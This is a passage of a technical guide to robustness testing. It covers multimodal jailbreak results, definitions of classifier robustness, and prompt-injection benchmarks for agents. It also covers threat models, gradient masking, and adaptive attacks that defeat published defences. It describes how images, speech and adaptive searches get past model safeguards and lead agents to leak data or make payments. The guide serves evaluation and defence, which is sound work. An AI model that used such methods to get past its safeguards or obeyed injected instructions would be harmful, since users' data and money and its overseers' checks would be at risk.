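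Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers at similar rates when requests used one type of input (6.83% and 7.25%), but Gemini 3 Pro did so far more often when requests combined sound, pictures and text (27.54% against 11.28%). Seven of the 11 models were weakest on some combination of sound and pictures, two on an image with text, two on speech with text, and none on text alone.

The most useful result for a tester concerns safety training. The team trained an open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, further on one of several datasets of safe behaviour. The table shows the share of understood requests that the model answered harmfully, both without extra training and after training on each of two of these datasets.

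| Extra safety training | Typed text | Words in an image | Speech | Words in an image plus speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62% | 62.32% | 49.75% | 61.30% |
| Text only (HH-Harmless) | 5.72% | 40.48% | 26.82% | 40.14% |
| Images and text (VLGuard) | 5.62% | 13.56% | 16.87% | 25.20% |

On a text-only test, the two trained versions' scores differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to tell them apart. But when the request appeared as words in an image, the version trained only on text gave harmful answers about three times as often as the other version.

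Five language models voted on whether each answer in this benchmark was harmful, and people reviewed the three-to-two splits. In a sample of 500 answers, the models' majority agreed with human judges about harm 89.6% of the time. Labeling errors might explain a gap of two or three percentage points, but they could not easily explain the gap between 40.48% and 13.56%.

The requests also contained no jailbreak wording, so the results show how models handle an unfamiliar format, not how well they withstand a determined attacker. Some people might not call these inputs adversarial, since ordinary phone users make spoken requests every day.

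### Why text results don't carry over

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on three models given written safety guidance. Moving 100 harmful instructions from text into images raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision, and from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

In their account of jailbreaks, Vassilev and colleagues offer the likely explanation that a model's general training can teach it to understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered. For instance, a model may learn to read handwriting from millions of images but learn to refuse dangerous requests only from typed conversations. A filter that inspects typed words similarly misses words in a picture, because they reach the model as pixels.

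Images and sound can be adjusted in smaller steps than words, so gradient searches work more directly on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that audio inputs often have less protection than text, and that speech with an accent or unusual pronunciation can get past safeguards while the model still interprets the words correctly.

Text is not always the safest channel. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compared jailbreaks on five models that accept both text and audio, and text attacks had the highest average success rate. Plain harmful requests rarely succeeded in either form. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who used different models and no jailbreak wording, but it means a speech-only test is no better a substitute for a full test than a text-only one. Failing a text test is still informative, since anyone who can type can exploit the weakness,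 but passing one mainly supports a claim about text.

A model can also get a good result because it doesn't understand the input, a problem Pan and colleagues corrected for. Chen and Ghadiyaram found that added speech barely affected PandaGPT, an older model, whose rate on WorldSense moved from 25.27% to 25.75%. They attribute this to the model's poor understanding of speech.

### Choosing which channels to test

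The scope of a test should list the input channels as well as the model's name and version. For a customer-service agent, these might include typed messages, uploaded screenshots, voice calls, document metadata, retrieved web pages, stored memory and tool results. "Text" is too broad a description because different attackers may control a customer's typed message and a paragraph from a retrieved web page.

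For each channel, the tester should record who can put content into it, whether the model can interpret that content, and whether the attacks used the channel alone or with others. The tester can easily do a basic check of interpretation by prompting the model to describe harmless images and recordings before trying any attacks, much as Pan and colleagues did.

Few teams can test every combination thoroughly, so it makes sense to start with the channels strangers can write to and the actions that would do the most damage, then add combined attacks on channels the agent normally uses together. If the helpdesk agent reads screenshots but the team tested only typed messages, the report should list screenshots as untested. If it said only that the test covered "user inputs", the buyer wouldn't know whether that included screenshots.

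## Which property has to be maintained

Suppose the helpdesk agent in OWASP's example shuts down when it reads the screenshot with the hidden instruction. The secret key is safe, but the customer gets no help. A tester who knows only that the agent must "maintain its performance" can't tell whether it passed. The requirement is also ambiguous for classifiers, where it could mean giving the same answer as before or giving the right answer.

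### Three conditions for a classifier

Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. The model's answers to them are f(x) and f(x′), and the true answers are c(x) and c(x′). A test could require any of these conditions:

- f(x′) = f(x): the model's answer doesn't change.
- f(x′) = c(x): the model gives the right answer for the original input.
- f(x′) = c(x′): the model gives the right answer for the altered input.

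Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found definitions based on all three in the research literature. They call these the prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, respectively. The error region is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong.

The three give the same result if the model was right about the original and the alteration didn't change the true answer. Faint noise on a correctly labelled photograph meets both assumptions, so many image tests can be run without choosing among them. The table shows what happens when an assumption fails. In every row, the original is a handwritten 3.

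| Model reads original as | People read altered image as | Model reads altered image as | f(x′) = f(x) | f(x′) = c(x) | f(x′) = c(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | Fails | Holds | Holds |

In the third row, someone has altered the 3 until people read it as an 8, and the model also reads it as an 8. Most people would call that correct, but two of the three conditions count it as a failure. A perfect classifier would therefore look fragile under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions if the permitted changes were large enough to turn one digit into another. For this reason, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default.

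Which property has to be maintained depends on the model's job. If a driver uses black tape to turn a 3 on a number plate into an 8, the police want the original number, so they need f(x′) = c(x). A model that sorts letters by the postcode on the envelope should read what is written there now.

The choice also depends on how much labeling each property requires. A program can check f(x′) = f(x) without knowing any true answers, and f(x′) = c(x) needs only the labels that came with the test set. Checking f(x′) = c(x′) may require people to look at every altered input. Testers usually calculate robust accuracy from the original labels, so it measures the corrupted-instance property, f(x′) = c(x).

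The definitions can also give very different robustness figures for the same model. Diochnos and colleagues analysed simple rules that give a positive answer only if every item on a list is present. Suppose an email is spam whenever it has two particular warning signs, but a filter flags it only if it has those two and 18 others. If each sign is present in half of all emails, independently of the rest, an attacker has to change 10 signs on average to change the filter's answer, which is the prediction-change definition. Making the answer differ from the original email's true label takes about 7.75 changes on average. Reaching an email that the filter gets wrong, which is the error-region definition, takes only about one, because the filter lets nearly everything through and the attacker only has to add whichever of the two real signs is missing. A vendor that used the prediction-change definition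 could therefore call this poor filter ten times as robust as under the error-region definition.

### A model that never changes its answer

A malware detector that labels every file "benign" is useless, but it is perfectly stable because no attack can change its answer. On a test set of 950 harmless files and 50 malicious ones, it satisfies f(x′) = f(x) for every file and has a clean accuracy of 95%. Its robust accuracy is also 95% if the attacks don't change whether a file is malicious. The problem becomes obvious only when the tester reports results for the malicious files separately, because the detector catches none of them.

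This detector would do well on one of the measures in ISO/IEC's 2025 draft. The draft suggests that low entropy, which means a model is confident in its answers, indicates higher robustness. A detector that always answered "benign" with complete confidence would have zero entropy, the best possible result. However, the draft also describes robustness as building on an existing level of performance, so a tester who followed all of it would also check whether the answers were right.

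### Models that ignore changes they should notice

Some defences push models towards giving the same answer for every input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that ignore small perturbations also ignore changes that should alter their answer. They used handwritten digits, the only image task on which models could then withstand fairly large perturbations.

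The team needed altered digits that stayed close to the originals but people read as different numbers. For each original, a program looked for the most similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to resemble it. One version of the attack limited how much each pixel could change (L∞), and another kept the number of changed pixels low (L0). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

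Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (median of 25 in successful cases) | Program | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

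The budget of 0.3 is a common one for digits, so this common test includes some images whose right answer has changed.

The team then tested models on the altered digits that people had read as a new number. When the program had changed only a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people on 80% of these digits, while five defended models agreed on 27% to 58%. At an L∞ limit of 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51% and one defended model on only 8%. On unaltered digits, all the models agreed with people 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

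One model had certified robustness, meaning its developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it would keep the original, correct label under any change within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered up to that limit, the model matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, f(x′) = c(x), and the correct label had changed for many of these digits.

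Choosing a better budget doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the nearest image that people would read as an 8 is 0.35 away from a certain 3. A model that keeps the answer 3 for every change up to 0.4 must get that 8 wrong. A budget of 0.3 avoids this, but the model can then misread images further away that people still see as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that designing a distance that always puts images with the same true label closer together is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

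Even models trained to withstand changes smaller than 0.1 ignored more real changes than the undefended network. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

The experiment used small samples and a very simple task, so the percentages are a poor guide to other models, but the mechanism is more general. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern that can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain while staying within 16/255, twice the common budget for small colour photographs. The mechanism could also affect text. For example, a filter trained to ignore one-word edits might give the same label to "I would never hurt you" and "I would hurt you".

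### ISO/IEC's four properties

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's series on neural networks, published by ISO/IEC (2023), covers mathematical proofs and has separate clauses for four properties. The 2025 draft, which is Part 3, describes the same four for statistical tests:

- Stability: the output doesn't change. In one of the draft's examples, a tester swaps neighbouring letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors and checks that the output stays the same.
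- Sensitivity: the output can change, but only within a limit. A guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which must keep each dose within the manufacturer's recommended range.
- Relevance: the output depends on the right parts of the input. For the classifier of vertical and horizontal lines described earlier, this check could show that the model was adding up the brightness and ignoring the line.
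- Reachability: a system that acts repeatedly in some environment reaches, or avoids, a certain set of states. A warehouse robot, for example, might have to avoid every aisle where someone is working.

The insulin pump shows why a tester can't require stability everywhere. If a patient's blood sugar actually rises, the dose should usually change. A pump that always delivered the same amount would pass a stability test while harming the patient.

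A model passes a sensitivity test in ISO/IEC's sense if its output varies little enough, even though "sensitive" ordinarily describes a model that small changes easily disrupt. AESIA uses "stability" more loosely than the draft, for the degree to which an output may change "in a controlled manner". A vendor that claims stability should therefore state whether the output stayed identical or only within a range.

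The detector that always answers "benign" passes any test of stability or sensitivity but fails a relevance test, because nothing in the file affects its answer. Relevance is hard to test at scale, since someone has to judge whether the model relied on sensible parts of each input. ISO/IEC warns in the draft that each explanation applies to only one input and that generalising from several explanations can amplify the judges' biases.

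Reachability comes closest to what people want from an AI agent, but the draft restricts statistical tests of it to systems with a small enough range of outputs, because a random search can miss rare sequences of actions. The range of an agent that can write any email seems far too large.

AESIA's main example shows that a test can miss the property it is meant to check. A system that looks for false reports should respond uniformly to small changes in wording, so that single keywords don't decide the result. To test this, the provider replaces 5% of the words in each report at random and studies how the output varies. This measures robustness to accidental changes, but a person who wanted a false report to pass would choose the words carefully. Some random replacements could also change what a report alleges, and then a different output might be correct.

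### Any circumstances or specified perturbations

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the overview that began the series, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which a note clarifies includes hardware failure. The 2025 draft repeats the phrase, but limits its definition of stability to "specified perturbations" and describes specifying them as the first step in assessing robustness.

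No test can confirm that a system meets the broad wording, and no system could meet it literally. For instance, a car can't read road signs with a cap over its camera. The narrow wording is testable, but it allows a provider to leave out the attacks its system fails. The draft recommends a written justification for the choice of perturbations, which at least helps a reader see what is missing. AESIA adds that providers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The broad wording is a useful design goal, but a published claim needs the narrow wording.

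The draft also accepts that people can provide part of the robustness. If its camera is covered, the car could still detect the fault and hand control to the driver. The tester should then measure both how well the system reads signs and how reliably it detects the fault and hands over control in time.

### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI Act leaves providers with two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but gives no metrics or acceptable limits. The paper concludes that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, because the answers depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

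They illustrate the first question with a video filter for children and a shoplifter detector. For the filter, precision is the share of videos it lets through that are harmless, and recall is the share of harmless videos it lets through. For the detector, precision is the share of flagged people who are shoplifters, and recall is the share of shoplifters it flags.

Suppose an attack lowers precision from 95% to 94% and recall from 95% to 60% in both systems. The children lose access to many harmless videos, but the share of harmful videos among those the filter allows rises only from 5% to 6%, so the filter has kept its most important property. The detector now misses 40% of shoplifters, and a shop that bought it to catch them would consider it a failure. If a provider reported only precision, both systems would look robust.

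For the second question, Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies that used neural networks designed for images to detect disease. In one, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six types of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, with no attacker involved. Both teams compared the same accuracy measure before and after the attacks or the switch to new images, but a good result in one study is not evidence of robustness to the threat in the other.

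Researchers chose different tests for the two systems, but both systems probably need both tests. Someone might alter an X-ray to support an insurance claim, and a hospital that buys the cancer model may prepare its slides differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

A more serious worry is that if robustness depends on context, providers can choose the context that suits them. Tamponi and colleagues also see this risk. They propose standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, that would list the relevant perturbations and recommend tests, along with a shared collection of methods that could be updated faster than a standard. ISO/IEC's draft, published about three weeks after their paper, addresses part of the criticism by requiring organisations to document the intended use and, where the chosen method needs it, the expected behaviour, but it doesn't prescribe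 what a medical system or a video filter has to withstand.

### Properties for generative systems and agents

A language-model agent has more than one property to maintain, and an attack may break one while leaving the others intact. For a travel assistant that can read web pages, send emails and make payments, a tester might check these separately:

- Correct answer: it gives the right check-out time even if a planted review contains a false one.
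- Refusal: it declines to write malware, however the user words the request.
- Confidentiality: it doesn't reveal the user's passport number to a stranger.
- Following the user's task: it books the hotel that the user chose.
- No unauthorised action: it doesn't make a payment that the user never requested.

An assistant that refused every request would score perfectly on refusal, confidentiality and avoiding unauthorised actions, but it would be as useless as the detector that labels every input "benign". Tests of an agent's security should therefore measure its usefulness too.

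*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the two separately. It places an agent in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank and gives it one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill. Every attack is an indirect prompt injection. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

A program compares the state of the environment before and after each run, for example to see whether money has moved. The team avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. AgentDojo has three main measures:

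- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Two models can have similar utility under attack but very different attack success rates. GPT-4o had a utility under attack of 50% and Claude 3 Opus 52%, but attackers achieved their goal in 48% of cases with GPT-4o and 11% with Claude 3 Opus. Command-R+ had the lowest attack success rate, about 1%, but completed only a quarter of user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well, so a low attack success rate may be a sign of incompetence. These models are several generations old, but the reasoning applies to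 any agent.

The team then added defences to GPT-4o. The table shows three of them. The paper gives two attack success rates for the undefended agent.

| Defence | User tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goals met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% or 58% |
| Detector that stops the agent if it finds an injection | 21% | 8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 67% | 28% |
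| Choosing the necessary tools before reading any outside data | 56% | 7.5% |

The detector and the tool filter are almost equal in the last column, but the agent completed over twice as many user tasks with the tool filter, a difference that a buyer who looked only at that column would miss. The detector raised too many false alarms, and each one ended the task. Security doesn't always reduce usefulness, since repeating the request improved both measures. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this defence would work against an attacker who planned for it.

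The tool filter mainly protects against unauthorised actions. For example, an agent asked only to summarise emails never gets the tool for sending them. The filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of cases. It also can't help when the attacker only wants to change an answer. The hotel that hid text on its web page to win recommendations could succeed even if the agent used only permitted tools.

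Newer defences can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on five models. Two filters that remove suspicious text also removed text that the agent needed, which reduced the share of tasks it completed when not under attack by between a quarter and a half on every model. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from and restricts what the agent can do with it, gave the best protection overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Some defences had a smaller effect on usefulness, such as Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls and lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points.

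Small trade-offs are harder to establish. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, a 2025 paper on training models to follow their instructions, an additional round of training reduced attack success on AgentDojo's easiest tasks from 0.91% to zero, while the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 31.8% to 28.2%. The confidence intervals for the two completion rates overlap considerably, so the loss of usefulness may be due to chance.

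An agent can also seem secure because it keeps asking for permission. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo and recorded no successful attacks under the default prompt. The runs showed that the agent had often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would be less likely to hide a weakness. For a real bank, asking before paying might be the right behaviour. If so, it should count as a separate property, and testers can check whether the agent asks at the right times.

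Sometimes it isn't clear what the user authorised. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an attacker who can edit the list can add a payment that looks like any other item. In *AutoDojo*, attacks with a fixed wording succeeded in 87.5% of such open-ended cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. Several defences prevented most of these attacks by allowing only tools that read data, but that restriction also stops the agent from doing most of a to-do list. The tester has to decide in advance whether the user's request covers whatever the list contains.

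A single attack can also target two properties. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to a stranger. The attack success rate was 0%, because the attack counts as successful only if the agent does both. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two. If it sent the email but didn't book the hotel, the benchmark would record a failed attack even though the user's information had leaked. Separate checks for confidentiality and unauthorised actions would have detected the leak.

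## What the attacker is assumed to know and do

In their AgentDojo study, Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repeating the user's request would stop an attacker who planned for it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this defence on the same benchmark in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, but a search designed to beat the defence succeeded in more than 95%. Because the same defence produced such different results against different attackers, a robustness score means little without a threat model.

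### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for a test of the helpdesk agent that reads screenshots might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent reveal the secret key |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows which model the agent uses and that a filter screens uploads, but hasn't seen the filter's weights |
| Access | The attacker can upload screenshots and read the replies |
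| Queries | 300 |
| Computing power | One rented graphics processor |
| Time | Two weeks |
| Human skill | Two experienced testers |

The attacker's goal can be any error (an untargeted attack) or a chosen one (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier, as the 3D-printed baseball showed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attack is more impressive if it causes a chosen error, because an untargeted one may only make the model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman. They consider a defence more impressive if it prevents every error.

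Access includes what the attacker gets back from the system. If a spammer lowers "free" by 0.1 in the toy spam filter and the message is still labeled "spam", the spammer can tell that the edit helped only by seeing the score. Nasr and colleagues therefore separate black-box attackers who see scores from those who see only the final answer. When they attacked detectors of malicious prompts, their automated search received each detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal.

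The number of queries matters most when the attacker has no copy of the model. One gradient-based method that Nasr and colleagues describe takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to produce about 20 tokens of text. Someone who has the weights can run all of these privately. They would take about six months through a service that allows one query a minute. Newer attacks can succeed with a few hundred queries, which would take a few hours at that rate.

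Human skill is the hardest part to standardise. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. Any one participant might not have broken them all, so a vendor that hires two testers for a week shouldn't expect the same coverage.

### White-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive tests

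White-box tests assume the attacker knows the most about the model, and black-box tests assume the least. Grey-box tests cover everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights.

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops inputs on one model and submits them to another, the target model. The attacker might train a substitute on similar data and use full knowledge of the substitute to attack it, hoping that the target model makes the same mistakes. This can work with very few queries to the target model.

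Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, in their definition of white-box attacks, but the two are different. A tester with access to every weight may still run a standard attack that isn't tailored to the defence, and an attacker without the weights can adapt by watching which attempts fail. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the second case against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

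| Test | A successful attack shows that | A failed attack leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | A failing input exists | A better search would find one |
| Grey-box | Partial knowledge is enough to find one | Full knowledge would help |
| Black-box | An outsider can find one | More queries or more knowledge would help |
| Transfer | Attacks made elsewhere work here | Attacks made for this model would work |
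| Adaptive | This defence can be beaten | More skilled attackers would beat it |

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. One detector they tested, a network trained to recognise altered images of handwritten digits as a separate class, caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured by L2 distance, was only 10% larger than for an undefended network.

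In theory, a white-box test is enough on its own, because an attacker with full knowledge can do anything an outsider can. Carlini and Wagner use this reasoning to skip black-box tests when a white-box attack has failed. The reasoning holds for the best possible attacker but not for every attack program a tester might run, since a gradient search can fail where a cruder search succeeds.

### Gradient masking

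Gradient masking happens when a defence makes the gradient useless for finding attacks, although inputs that fool the model still exist. Suppose the owner of the toy spam filter rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring an email. A tiny change to a feature now makes no difference to the score, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it never moves. A tester who ran only this search would report no successful attacks. But the altered email in the worked example has feature values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, which rounding doesn't change, so it still scores −0.3 and gets past the filter.

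Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence's design can cause this:

- It includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient.
- It adds randomness, so the gradient from a single run is misleading.
- It passes the input through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Each has a workaround. For rounding, a tester can often compute the direction of the search as if the rounding step weren't there.

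Masking can also be accidental. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established training method, masks gradients under certain settings. Outside image classification, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. Researchers had changed the gradients but kept testing with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more private information.

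A reader can often spot signs of masking in a published report. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes reveal failures that a gradient search missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. This should be impossible, because the attacker could simply submit a different picture.

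Masking can occur without any of these signs, so their absence doesn't prove that a test was sound. But readers can't check for most of the signs if a report gives results for only one attack at one budget.

### Defences that failed when retested

Four studies retested published defences with stronger attacks.

| Study | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors of adversarial examples | All ten evaded |
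| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defences accepted at one conference | Six fully circumvented, one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences from three conferences | All thirteen circumvented |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Twelve defences for language models | All twelve bypassed, most with over 90% attack success |

The first three are now dated. They mostly concern small image classifiers, and their percentages do not apply to current models. They are still useful as a record of testers' mistakes.

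Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. Six were significantly less effective than believed, even against an attacker who made no effort to evade them. When the attacker targeted the detector, five of the ten gave no extra protection and three gave only a little. The other two helped only on simple images.

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. On small colour photographs, with a budget of about 8/255, the robust accuracy of four of them fell to between 0% and 9%. The researchers kept to the threat model in each original paper, so their attacks couldn't be dismissed as falling outside it.

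Adversarial training, which trains a model on new attacks computed during training, withstood the retest. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 47%, but this didn't contradict the original claims. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, and its robustness doesn't carry over to other threat models.

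By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) therefore asked in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences to cover different ideas, and reported on all of them. Most added no robustness. Many of the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, so the original testers had lacked the right approach rather than better tools.

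The twelve language-model defences included special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. One, MetaSecAlign, allowed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, but 96% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these results, because they used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence.

The four samples weren't random, so they can't show what share of all defences would fail, but other retests had similar results. *Auto-ART* reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lowered the measured robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over ten percentage points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study of eight published defences against indirect prompt injection, in which adaptive attacks beat each one more than half the time. A vendor's own test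 of a new defence therefore deserves some suspicion, even if the vendor calls the test adaptive.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Google DeepMind's newest results show how much a score depends on the attacker's ability. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes while searching for prompt injections. The agents had up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks a model to book a tutoring session, and the agents try to make it record someone's vital signs instead.

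The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted every attempt. The first three result columns count only the first 150 queries.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
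| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. More than half of the successful attacks on it came after the first 150 queries. Its resistance to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning.

The experiment probably overstates the danger to users in some respects. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, to measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that records vital signs by mistake might still refuse to send money to a stranger. In a smaller test with the surrounding defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 AgentDojo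 scenarios within 25 queries.

Smaller models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate on a small Qwen model, averaged across several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that performed best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

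### Defences that held up

The most encouraging results in 2026 come from defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive AI attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because the code can be given the secret to look for. A filter that recognises a misleading summary would be much harder to write.

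Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick Progent into allowing a harmful action succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to about 26%.

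This evidence is weaker than it may look. The agent used a small model, and attacks never succeeded in one of the three simulated workplaces, even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction to fool Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack. Their company also builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim to have settled the question.

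*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a different defence in which the application labels each piece of text by its source and the model gives less weight to untrusted sources. It reports that this reduced the success rate of two white-box attacks from about 50% to below 1.5%. However, the paper tests its own defence with attacks from earlier work, the practice that misled many of the testers in 2020. Nasr and colleagues also consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, so an independent test with other kinds of attack would be more convincing.

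### What AISVS and prEN 18282 require

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* assigns each of its requirements a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, and level 2 is the recommended minimum for most systems in production. Level 3 is for cases such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries.

The working draft of the robustness chapter, *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, requires tests against known attacks at level 1 but tests against adaptive attacks only at level 3. Detectors also need adaptive tests only at level 3. A customer-service agent could therefore reach level 2 after being tested only against fixed attacks, the kind of test that made MetaSecAlign look almost unbeatable.

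This order has a practical reason. Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis, and small companies may not have anyone who can do that. For language models, automated attackers like those of Kurakin and colleagues weaken this argument, though they don't replace skilled people. A framework could reasonably require at least an automated adaptive test at level 2 for any agent that can spend money or send private data.

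Under the draft's level 3 requirement, testers must use adaptive attacks to confirm that robustness hasn't measurably fallen between releases. A model that resisted 5% of attacks both last year and this year would meet that condition, so a buyer would also need to set a minimum score.

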